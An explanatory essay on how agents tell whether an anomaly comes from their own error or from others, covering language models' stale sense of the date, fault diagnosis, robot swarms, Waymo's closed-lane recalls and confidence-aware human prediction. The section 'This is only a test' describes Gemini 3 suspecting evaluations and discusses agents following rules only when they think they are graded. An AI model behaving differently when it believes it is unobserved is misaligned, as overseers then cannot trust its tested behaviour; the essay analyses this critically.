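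Even this method can't distinguish two rooms of the same shape from a single set of measurements. Elga's principle doesn't require the robot to split its confidence evenly between them, because there is only one robot, so its being in one room and its being in the other are different possible worlds. The robot can therefore favour the room it was heading for. If there were two identical robots with identical records, one in each room, the principle would apply, and each robot should be equally confident that it is in either room.

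### When the date is stale

Language models can make a similar mistake about time. People keep using a model for months or years after its training cutoff, and if nobody tells it how much time has passed, it may act as though none has.

Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, the model insisted it was still 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, but it accused him of fabricating them to trick it and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation. He then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, it checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

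Gemini reasonably noticed that a user can forge a screenshot. Its bigger mistake was its prior assumption that its training data had only just ended. It could have ruled that out, because developers need time to train and test a model before they release it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists a declared cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, and one of November 2024 for Grok-4, which it dates to August 2025. If a model typically comes out eight months after its cutoff and stays in use for another 16 (invented figures), then on an average day of use its information is 16 months old.

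To estimate the date this way, a model has to start from its training cutoff, and many models get their own cutoff wrong. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025 and looked for the point where their answers suddenly got worse. Grok-4's knowledge extended to late 2024, but it gave its cutoff as November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its answers got worse and nearly three years before the cutoff OpenAI had declared.

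Access to current news doesn't always help. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro still had trouble believing its own search results. When a user asked who led the US Department of War, it answered correctly, but a summary of its reasoning showed that it had suspected the articles were satire or came from an alternate reality, because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether its system clock was wrong or somebody had put it in a special testing mode. It almost always reached a reasonable answer after a good deal of wasted effort. But an agent checking whether others have broken a rule may need to accept that an article about a new law is real before it can see that the others are obeying that law.

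Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that the obvious fix, putting the date in the model's instructions, may change what a model says about the date without changing the rest of its behaviour. They asked the model what year it was, and they also gave it sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked which verb it predicted next. A model that predicts "was" treats the year as past, while one that predicts "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense becomes less likely than the other tenses.

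The main test used OLMo2-1B, a small open model, which the researchers had trained further with a year in its instructions. They then told it that the current year was each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in turn. It stated the year it had been given in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, even when the model had just been told that it was living in the 23rd century. The researchers ran the same test on a larger OLMo2 model and on models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. (The number in each name gives its approximate size in billions of parameters.)

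| Model | Stated year matched | Year implied by verb tense matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model did best, but it still used the wrong tense for nearly half the years. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since the two next-largest Qwen models were among the worst.

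The year implied by a model's verb tenses and the year it states seem to come from different stages of training. OLMo2 models acquired the implied year while learning to predict ordinary text, and they learned to state a consistent year only later, from examples of how to follow instructions. When the researchers edited the small OLMo2 model's parameters to change its tenses, the implied year moved to within six years of the target in all eight cases, but the model still output 2022 or 2023 as the current year. Edits that corrected the stated year did not change the tenses to match.

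These models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, and choosing a verb is very different from judging whether somebody has broken the law. A date in the prompt can affect which facts a model recalls. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, traced how four open models use a year to choose between facts, such as which football club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 and in 2020. They analysed only questions that the models had answered correctly, so their work explains how a date can help, but not how often. A date also can't help a model recall a rule that it never saw in training.

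The Stanford results show that asking an agent what year it is would be a poor way to check whether it is up to date, because it could answer correctly and still apply an old rule. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, it relied on older and less protective American standards. It didn't mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. An inspector with the same information would have overlooked a problem in a European factory. In other cases, outdated information could lead an agent to accuse people of breaking a rule that no longer exists.

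### "This is only a test"

An agent that can't make sense of what it sees may conclude that none of it is real. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 frequently believed it was in an evaluation when it was doing ordinary work. In one conversation, a writer asked it to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. Gemini 3's instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, but it thought that date was in the future. It also didn't believe that GPT-5 was a real model, so it decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. In another conversation, it denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed.

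The post also reports that the model could reproduce a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that researchers put in files of test questions so that developers can exclude those files from training data. This suggests that Google had trained Gemini 3 on material from many tests. Such training could plausibly have made the model quicker to suspect another test, but the string doesn't show that it did.

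An agent's outdated sense of the date and its suspicion that it is in a test reinforce each other. Suppose an agent starts out 10% confident that it is in a test, then reads a headline that it thinks is 50 times more likely to appear in a test than in reality. The odds of a test rise from 1:9 to 50:9, or about 85%. But the headline only seems so unlikely because the agent thinks it is still the year its training ended. If it allowed for two years of news it hadn't seen, it might find a strange headline about as likely in reality as in a test, and its confidence would stay at 10%. More headlines wouldn't strengthen the case much, because a single mistake about the date could make all of them look invented.

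An agent can also easily explain away apparent violations by suspecting a test. If every supplier seems to be colluding, or every other agent skips a required approval, a tester could have written it that way. A tester could also have written any evidence that the situation is real, as Gemini assumed when Karpathy showed it the news. An agent that reasons like this can't use further evidence to learn whether the situation is real, because it expects the same evidence either way.

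Still, the suspicion is sometimes reasonable, because developers do test their models in made-up situations, and an agent may know this. Suppose a developer runs a scenario 99 times as a test, it happens once in reality, and the agent can't tell the difference. If the agent knew these numbers, then by Elga's principle it should be 99% confident that it was in a test. It usually won't know them, so Weatherson's worry about exact figures applies. If it merely imagines that somebody might have built such a test, it is more like the person who imagines being a brain in a vat, and the principle gives it no reason to take the idea seriously.

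The agent also has to consider what happens if it is wrong, however confident it is. Dr. Evil surrenders when he is only 50% confident of being the duplicate, because being wrong would be so bad for him. Suppose an agent is asked to wipe a company's records, and all the other agents have approved the request without the required signature. Asking a human first causes a delay as bad as 1 unit of damage, while wiping real records does 1,000 units. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a test should expect 10 units of damage from going ahead (1% of 1,000), so it should ask. It would need to be more than 99.9% sure for wiping the records to be the better choice, even if it didn't care at all how it did in the test.

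All 100 agents in the example have the same evidence, so if they reason in the same way, they will all reach the same decision. If they decide that nothing is at stake and delete the records, 99 of them will be right about that, but the other will have destroyed a real company's records.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can also cause harm by trying to pass. If it follows the rules only because it thinks it is being graded, its developer will conclude that it is safe and give it real work, where it may behave differently once it stops suspecting a test. If it mistakes real work for a test, it may do what it thinks an examiner wants, such as report an innocent supplier.

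An agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation is most dangerous when it keeps the agent from considering that it has made an ordinary mistake. A self-driving car that meets hundreds of oncoming vehicles and decides it must be in a simulation has explained them all, so it no longer has any reason to check whether it missed an exit, or to pull over.

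## How robots trace an anomaly to themselves or to others

Robots constantly get sensor readings that don't match what they expected. Engineers handle these mismatches with methods called fault detection and isolation. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and isolation means finding out which part is responsible. A robot can often detect a fault without being able to isolate it. James is in the same position on the motorway, since he can tell from the headlights that something is wrong but not what it is.

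### A reading that doesn't fit

Suppose a self-driving car is following a lorry. The car uses the lorry's last known position and both vehicles' speeds to predict that its radar will measure a gap of 40 metres, but the radar measures 42. The difference between a sensor's reading and a model's prediction of that reading is called the residual, which here is 2 metres.

Whether 2 metres is a lot depends on how much error is normal. Say that the car's predictions typically miss by 0.4 metres and the radar by 0.3 (invented figures, which a statistician would call standard deviations). If these errors are independent, the expected spread of the residual is the square root of 0.4² + 0.3², or 0.5 metres. The car then calculates

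(residual ÷ expected spread)² = (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16

If nothing is wrong and the errors follow a bell curve, this number follows a chi-squared distribution. It exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time and 10.8 only 0.1% of the time, so a result of 16 almost certainly means something is wrong. With several sensors, the car adds the squared figures and compares the total with a higher threshold, because more sensors produce more ordinary error. The 1% threshold is 9.2 for two independent sensors and 23.2 for ten.

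A low threshold causes false alarms. A car that runs this test ten times a second with the 1% threshold will get one every ten seconds, on average. If it waits for three alarms in a row, and the errors are independent between tests, it will get a false alarm only about once every 28 hours. Errors usually persist for longer than a tenth of a second, so the real rate would be higher. Waiting also delays the car's response to a real fault.

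The expected spread is part of the car's world model and may be wrong too. If it is too large, the car will accept almost any reading, and if it is too small, the car will treat normal readings as faults. The test can also miss a sensor that drifts slowly. The car adjusts its estimate a little towards each new reading, so its next prediction drifts along with the sensor and the residual stays small.

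The biggest limitation is that a single residual, the difference between a prediction and a reading, doesn't show which of the two is wrong or why. The extra 2 metres could mean that the radar is faulty, the car has misjudged its own speed, or the lorry has accelerated.

### Finding the faulty part

To find the cause, the car needs redundant measurements. Suppose it can measure its speed with a wheel sensor, a satellite receiver and a camera. If only one is faulty, comparing their readings in pairs shows which one.

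| Faulty part | Wheels and receiver | Wheels and camera | Receiver and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensor | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Satellite receiver | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Camera | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

If only one part has failed, it is the one that all the failed comparisons have in common. For James, every failed comparison is between another driver's direction and his own belief about which side he is on, while the other drivers' directions all agree with one another. If there is only one fault, then, it is in his belief. But a misplaced sign would produce the same pattern by making hundreds of drivers wrong together.

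Satellite navigation uses redundancy in this way. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal. It needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Aircraft receivers check the signals with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). According to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995), five satellites may be enough to detect a large position error, but identifying the faulty satellite takes at least six. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* gives pilots the same numbers.

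With five satellites, the receiver can leave out any one of them and calculate a position from the other four. Four signals can normally be made to fit four unknowns, so all five versions look equally good on their own. If the versions disagree with one another, at least one signal must be wrong, but the receiver can't tell which. With six satellites, leaving one out still leaves five, and five signals fit together only if they are all sound. If one satellite is faulty, only the version without it will fit. (The satellites also have to be well spread across the sky.)

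The way the receiver handles its own clock is a good model for an agent that has to consider its own error. A radio signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond. If every satellite seems to be 300 metres too far away, the receiver corrects its own clock by a microsecond rather than reporting that all the satellites are faulty, because its designers included its own error among the unknowns. It would make the same correction if all the satellites' clocks were wrong by the same microsecond, since the signals would look the same. It would then have the wrong time but the right position, so the mistake would be harmless for navigation.

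A receiver also sometimes has to detect a faulty satellite itself, because outside warnings can arrive too late. According to the European Space Agency, the ground stations of older systems could take up to a few hours to identify a faulty satellite and tell users. The agency puts the probability of a GPS failure at about 1 in 10,000 per hour, but some operations require the risk of an undetected failure to stay below 1 in 10 million. The receiver's own check can therefore miss no more than about one failure in a thousand.

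These checks test whether signals are consistent with one another, so someone who forged every signal to fit the same false position could pass all of them.

### Units that test one another

Agents that watch each other for rule-breaking have a harder problem, because each one judges the others and may itself be at fault. In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien published a model of this problem for computers with many processors, in which each processor can test others and pass or fail them. As *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017) explains, a result is reliable if and only if the processor that ran the test is fault-free. A faulty processor may pass or fail any processor it tests, whether or not that processor is faulty.

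A system is t-diagnosable if the test results are always enough to identify every faulty unit, provided that no more than t units are faulty. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) credits Hakimi and Amin with proving in 1974 that a system of n units must meet two conditions. At least t other units must test each unit, and

n ≥ 2t + 1

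Sound units must outnumber faulty ones for the tests to show which are faulty. Suppose two of four units, W, X, Y and Z, may be faulty. If W and X pass each other and fail Y and Z, while Y and Z pass each other and fail W and X, either pair could be the sound one.

Suppose five units test one another. A fails B, C, D and E, while those four pass one another and fail A. If any of the four is sound, its results are correct, so the other three are also sound and A is faulty. That leaves three possibilities: only A is faulty, only the other four are faulty, or all five are faulty.

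| Faulty units | Number faulty | Fits the results? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes |
| B, C, D and E | 4 | Yes |
| All five | 5 | Yes |
| Any other combination | 0 to 4 | No |

If at most three units can be faulty, A must be the faulty one, but if four can be faulty, A may be the only sound unit in the system. The test results are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the limit, which has to come from outside the tests.

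More testing among the same five units wouldn't help. *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) states Dahbura and Masson's general condition for telling two possible sets of faulty units apart. A unit outside both sets has to test a unit that belongs to only one of them. Here the two sets are A alone and the other four units, so no unit is outside both.

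Suppose a sixth unit, F, tests all five, and at most four of the six can be faulty. If F fails A and passes the others, A must be faulty, because otherwise at least five units would be. But if F passes A and fails the others, F's results alone don't show that A is sound, because either B, C, D and E are faulty or A and F are.

A fixed limit on the number of faults is a simple substitute for a prior. If each of the original five units independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, A failing alone is nearly a million times as likely as the other four failing together. But if B, C, D and E run software that A doesn't, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a bad update has broken it, A failing alone is only about ten times as likely. (Both figures ignore how likely faulty units are to produce these particular results.) Similarly, a limit of two wrong-way drivers on the motorway is reasonable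 unless a moved sign could have misdirected many drivers at once.

Researchers still use the 1967 model, sometimes with extra assumptions. *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025) studies a version in which every sound unit has at least g sound neighbours. Even with g set to one, this assumption would imply that A is faulty in the five-unit case, because if A were sound, it would have no sound neighbour. The assumption may well be reasonable for systems with many processors, but an agent that used it to judge whether everyone else is breaking a rule would be assuming that nobody is ever the only one to get it right.

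In the original model, a central observer interpreted the results. Hosseini, Kuhl and Reddy later removed the observer and had the units share their results, so that each sound unit could work out which units were faulty. This guarantee covers only the sound units. If A is faulty, it may also misinterpret the results and conclude that the other four are to blame, so it is safer to let another unit decide what happens to A.

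### When rare behaviour counts as faulty

The 1967 model assumes that a sound unit can recognise a fault when it tests for one. Recognising faults is difficult in a robot swarm, a large group of robots that each act on what they can sense nearby, because the designers may not have specified every kind of normal behaviour in advance. One solution is to learn what is normal from the swarm.

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, use an algorithm inspired by the immune system. The robots observe one another, and the algorithm tolerates behaviour that is common and persistent but treats rare behaviour as a sign of a fault. (This is Anders Christensen, a roboticist, rather than the philosopher who wrote about the restaurant bill.)

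The method's advantage is that it can adapt to a new task. If all the robots stop searching and start carrying objects, none of them looks unusual, but a robot that missed the change would stand out. A car using the same logic on the motorway would rightly suspect itself if it had missed an exit or hadn't been informed that the police had reversed the carriageway.

The method fails when too many robots share a fault. In a simplified version, a swarm of 20 robots treats a behaviour as faulty if fewer than a quarter of them show it. One robot with a jammed wheel makes up 5% of the swarm, so the others identify it correctly. If a bad software update makes ten robots drive in circles, neither group is small enough to raise an alarm. If the update affects 16, the swarm flags the four working robots because they make up only 20% of it.

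Other tests don't depend on what most of the swarm is doing. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* describes one inspired by fireflies, in which robots flash their lights in sync with their neighbours. A robot that has lost power stops flashing, and a working neighbour could notice this even if most of the swarm had stopped too. But this kind of test avoids the majority's errors only because it checks for something much simpler than good judgement, so a robot with the wrong map could flash in perfect time while driving to the wrong place.

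*Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* reports that individual failures can seriously disrupt a whole swarm, contrary to early hopes that a large swarm could ignore a few faulty members. A partly failed robot is especially harmful if it can still communicate, because it continues to influence the others. An AI agent with a false belief about a rule could do similar damage, because it could still send convincing messages.

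### Reports between connected vehicles

Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and direction by radio several times a second. Each message has a digital signature, which shows that it came from a registered sender but not that its contents are true. Receiving vehicles therefore check whether messages are plausible, for example by checking that they don't place a car in two locations at once, or by comparing the car's reported position with their own radar readings. A vehicle that finds a problem can send a misbehaviour report to a central authority, which may revoke the suspect vehicle's certificates so that others stop trusting its messages.

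The reporting vehicle uses its own position to check everyone else's. Suppose its estimate of that position is 6 metres too far east. When it adds its radar measurements to the estimate, every neighbour appears to be about 6 metres east of the position that neighbour broadcasts. In this invented example, the last of the five neighbours really is broadcasting a false position.

| Neighbour | Apparent error in its claimed position | Difference from the median error |
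|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 m | 0.0 m |
| 2 | 5.9 m | −0.2 m |
| 3 | 6.0 m | −0.1 m |
| 4 | 6.2 m | 0.1 m |
| 5 | 14.0 m | 7.9 m |

A vehicle that reported every error above 3 metres would flag all five neighbours as faulty, four of them wrongly. If it first subtracted the median error of 6.1 metres, it would flag only the fifth. The median would also be a reason for the vehicle to check its own position, since independent faults would be unlikely to shift four other cars by nearly the same distance in the same direction.

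The four neighbours could still share a fault, for example if they all applied the same wrong correction to their satellite positions. Subtracting the median would then hide a real error. Their positions relative to one another would still be correct, but the reporter would be wrong to adjust its own position to match theirs.

The authority can look for the same pattern across many reports. If a vehicle accuses every vehicle it meets, while those vehicles accept one another's messages, it is in the same position as unit A, and the authority will often be right to suspect it. But a reporter driving through an area where a jammer has disrupted every other vehicle's receiver would produce the same pattern. The authority has a better chance of telling these cases apart when reports include raw measurements and the reporter's claimed position, not just an accusation.

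Counting accusers can also be unreliable. To protect drivers' privacy, connected vehicles change their certificates regularly and may hold several valid ones at once. Unless the authority can link those certificates, one faulty or malicious vehicle could appear to be several independent witnesses.

### A world model that raises its own alarm

The methods so far compare an agent's model with a reading or with another agent. A model's own uncertainty may also reveal an unfamiliar situation before anything has gone wrong. In robotics, a learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, so that a robot can simulate actions before taking them. A common measure of the network's uncertainty is the entropy of its prediction, which is low when the network puts nearly all the probability on one outcome. But a network can make a very confident prediction about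 a situation unlike any in its training data.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, trained models to report separately how much experience supports each prediction. They call the shortfall doubt:

doubt = W ÷ (W + S)

S is how much evidence the network has about what happens after this action in this situation, and W is a constant, set to 2 in their example. Doubt is 100% when S is 0, 50% when S is 2, and 1% when S is 198. They show that a widely used type of world model behaves as if its doubt were always 1%, which would mean it had the same amount of evidence for everything, including things that have never happened to it.

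Doubt matters more when a robot plans several steps ahead, because each imagined step starts from the last one. The researchers therefore multiply the trust in each step, which is

trust = (1 − doubt) ÷ (1 − minimum doubt)

If the minimum doubt is 1%, a step with 10% doubt has a trust of about 0.91. After ten such steps, the robot should give the imagined future about 39% of the weight it would give a fully trusted one.

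In one experiment, the model raised an alarm before each of 20 falls by a simulated robot, but the entropy of its predictions gave no warning of any. In another, the researchers trained four types of model in a maze and then opened a door to a previously sealed room. They scored each measure by how often it was higher for a random view of the new room than for a random familiar view, so guessing would score 0.5.

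| Type of model | Doubt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Entropy did worse than guessing for three of the four. The new room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, so the models made sharp predictions about it and seemed more certain there than in familiar places.

The robot can also act on its doubt. Wen and colleagues repainted the far half of a dead end and had the robot turn round whenever its doubt stayed above the alarm line for three frames in a row. It reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 when it ignored its doubt. That compares only one run with another, but across two altered mazes the robot turned round 145 times, 143 of them in a room that had changed.

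This alarm detects unfamiliarity, which can occur without error. When the researchers repainted the dead end, they left the walls in place, so the robot's knowledge of the layout was still correct. A motorway full of oncoming vehicles would presumably raise the alarm too, whether the car had missed an exit or a sign had misled everyone else. The car would have reason to stop relying on its predictions, but it couldn't determine from the alarm who was wrong.

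Doubt also falls with experience, even if the experience is misleading. The instructor who thought criticism helped her students had plenty of evidence for her predictions, but she was wrong about what caused the results. A robot that learned in a similar way could have very little doubt and still have the wrong explanation.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. These incidents are a real example of a conflict between an agent's plan and its surroundings, because a car's plan may treat a lane as open while signs and cones show that it is closed.

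Waymo described the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers file with the US road safety regulator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the numbers from a second recall in November.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
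| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |

In the first recall report, Waymo wrote that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. In either case, an observer would see the car drive between the cones. But software that doesn't recognise the zone treats the lane as open and detects no conflict, while software that gives more weight to avoiding another hazard has detected the conflict and resolved it badly. Waymo didn't specify whether one or both failures occurred, and it left the form's field for the cause blank.

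The remedy addressed both. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better and prioritise them over other hazards. The cars would also slow down when they detected that they *might* be in a construction zone. The company also made operational changes to identify planned closures. A list of these closures is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on what the car's cameras see, but it can't cover unplanned closures, such as police road blocks.

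Other cars in the same fleet would have been a poor check. If a Waymo in the Bay Area on 18 May had compared its route only with those of the other six, the routes would have matched. A rule that treats rare behaviour as faulty might have flagged a car that stayed out of the closed lanes.

Waymo resumed driving on freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June, but the incidents started again in the autumn. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to pass the rolling road block on Interstate 280. According to Rivers, it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo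 driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as saying the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

A repair also tests the diagnosis behind it. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three of its cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The update clearly hadn't solved the whole problem, but this doesn't show whether Waymo had misunderstood the cause or fixed only part of it. Waymo then took its driverless cars off all freeways while it worked on another remedy.

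## When people do not behave as a robot's model predicts

A robot that works near people has to predict where they will go next. An unexpected movement is ambiguous in the same way as a sensor reading that doesn't fit, because either the person is behaving oddly or the robot's model of that person is wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed a way for the robot to respond sensibly before it knows which is true.

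### A formula for imperfect people

Their method starts from a common model of human behaviour called noisy rationality. It assumes that people usually choose the best action for reaching their goal, but sometimes choose a worse one, and that bad mistakes are rarer than small ones:

probability of an action = exp(βQ) ÷ (sum of exp(βQ) over all the available actions)

Q is the action's value to the person according to the robot's model. If the model assumes that somebody is walking to a door, steps towards the door have a higher Q than steps away from it. β (beta) sets how closely the person's actions follow these values. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always takes the action with the highest Q.

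Suppose a person can go straight on or turn aside, and the model assigns going straight a value 2 points higher. If β is 1, the person turns aside with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or about 12%. If β is 0, the probability is 50%.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) reinterprets β, traditionally called the rationality coefficient, as the robot's confidence in its own model of the person. A person who keeps making apparently bad choices may have a good reason that the model leaves out, so a low β means only that the model explains their behaviour poorly. The robot considers several values of β and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the person acts.

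Suppose the robot in the example starts by giving equal weight to β = 1 and β = 0. Each turn aside is about 4.2 times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.119).

| Times the person has turned aside | Weight on β = 0 | Predicted chance of turning aside next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% |
| 1 | 81% | 43% |
| 2 | 95% | 48% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% |

After three "wrong" choices, the robot has almost no confidence in its model and treats the next choice as a coin toss. In an open room, where people can walk in any direction, the same loss of confidence spreads the prediction over a much larger area. Fisac and colleagues' robot rejects any point on its route where it calculates a collision risk above 1%, so a wider prediction makes it keep further away. To regain confidence, the robot would have to see the person go straight eight times in a row before β = 1 became the more likely value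 again. Between observations, the researchers let the weights drift back towards equality, which makes older behaviour count for less and speeds up recovery.

The robot never has to decide whether the person is irrational or its model is wrong. The person might be drunk, stepping around a puddle that the robot's camera can't see, or heading for a door that isn't on its map. All three would lower β, and in each case the robot should give the person more room.

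However, a low β is a poor description of people who are all doing the same unexpected thing. If James predicted the other drivers this way, with the same numbers, he would be 99% sure of β = 0 after three oncoming cars. He would then think the next car equally likely to be on either side, even after ten in a row had been on the "wrong" one. If β were 0, the chance of all ten being on that side would be 1 in 1,024. A model with the two directions swapped would make that about 290 times more likely. James would be right to slow down when β fell, but he should also look for a better model. Fisac and colleagues similarly suggest using a fall in confidence as a signal to re-estimate the rest of the model.

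### Whether it prevents collisions

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations with a small flying robot. One version of the robot estimated β as it went. Another kept β at 10, so it always relied on its model, and a third kept β at 0.05, so it rarely did.

When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid spilled coffee that the robot didn't know about, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. In the last test, people walked to two places that the robot knew about and then to one that it didn't. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. These results are encouraging, but the tests were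 fairly easy because they involved one walker at a time, who didn't react to the robot.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to drivers, who react to one another. The robot car has a safety monitor that takes over the controls when a collision might otherwise become unavoidable. The monitor prepares only for actions that are reasonably likely under a model of the other driver, and it prepares for a wider range of actions as β falls. Preparing for everything the other driver could physically do would be safe, but the monitor would constantly interrupt.

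The researchers simulated a robot car merging into a roundabout, with 20 interactions for each type of driver. The table shows how often the monitor took over.

| Simulated driver | Override rate, worst-case monitor | Override rate, monitor that estimates β |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the robot car as the model expects | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Responds in the same way, but less consistently | 29.8 | 7.3 |
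| Distracted, and ignores the robot car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

There were no collisions with either monitor. But when the researchers removed only the estimate of β from the model, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. The monitor's override rate was only 11.3, because its predictions had excluded what the driver then did.

In another variation, the monitor estimated β, but its model wrongly assumed that all drivers ignore one another. Drivers who cooperated with the robot car therefore seemed irrational, and β stayed low. There were no collisions, but the override rate was 24.7, slightly worse than the worst-case monitor's rate with the same kind of driver. Such a robot would be safe but hesitant. It might detect the error by comparing β across drivers. A low β for nearly all of them would suggest a fault in the model, since so many drivers are unlikely to be distracted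 independently.

### How long detection takes

Caution helps only if it comes in time. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculated how quickly a robot could discover that its model was wrong. In the simulation, the robot assumed that a person in a bookshop was walking to the door. It considered two values of β, 0 and 1, and observed the person about every 0.45 seconds. The researchers looked for the shortest time in which the robot could become 90% sure that β was 0.

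With equal starting weights, this took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where the person began. A person walking at the simulated speed of 0.6 metres a second covers about 1.6 metres in 2.72 seconds. Real delays would usually be longer, because these figures assume the person moves in whatever way exposes the mistake fastest.

Detection was quickest in the open space near the door, where someone who didn't want to leave could walk away from it. It was slowest in a cramped corner, where avoiding the furniture required the same moves whether the person was heading for the door or somewhere else. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots stay more cautious in such places.

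Detection also takes longer if the robot starts out too sure of its model. In the earlier example, two turns aside were enough to put more than 90% of the weight on β = 0. If the robot had started with 99% on β = 1, it would have needed five.

The same study shows the danger of abandoning caution too soon. A simulated robot car was turning left across the path of a human driver, who might go straight or turn. When the robot car started out treating both as equally likely and committed to one prediction after a third of a second, the cars collided on average. When it instead guarded against both possibilities for the longest time it could need to become 90% sure, the average gap between the cars was 0.55 metres. It also finished closer to its destination than a car that guarded against both throughout.

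Faster computers have since made the method more practical. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier systems handled at most two people and required robots to move slowly. The new system runs many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and updates its predictions 125 times a second, 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. The researchers demonstrated it on a real robot moving among several people. But faster updates can't help much in a cramped corner, where the robot has to wait for the person to do something informative.

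### When a correction makes no sense to the robot

A robot may also misunderstand what people want it to do. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people who push it while it moves. The arm has a list of things people might care about, such as keeping the cup close to the table. If someone pushes the arm to keep the cup upright, and "upright" isn't on the list, an ordinary learning method will attribute the push to something else on the list.

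Their method compares each push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features in the arm's model. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. A push that goes mostly sideways and lowers the cup slightly is inefficient, so the person was probably trying to correct something else. β is then low, so the arm learns little from the push.

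Twelve people corrected the arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature that wasn't on its list. In those two, the arm ended up closer to the desired behaviour when it estimated β than when it learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). The researchers found no difference in the other two. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the arm estimated β, but they didn't rate the arm significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because estimating β stops the arm from learning something false but can't teach it about a feature missing from its list.

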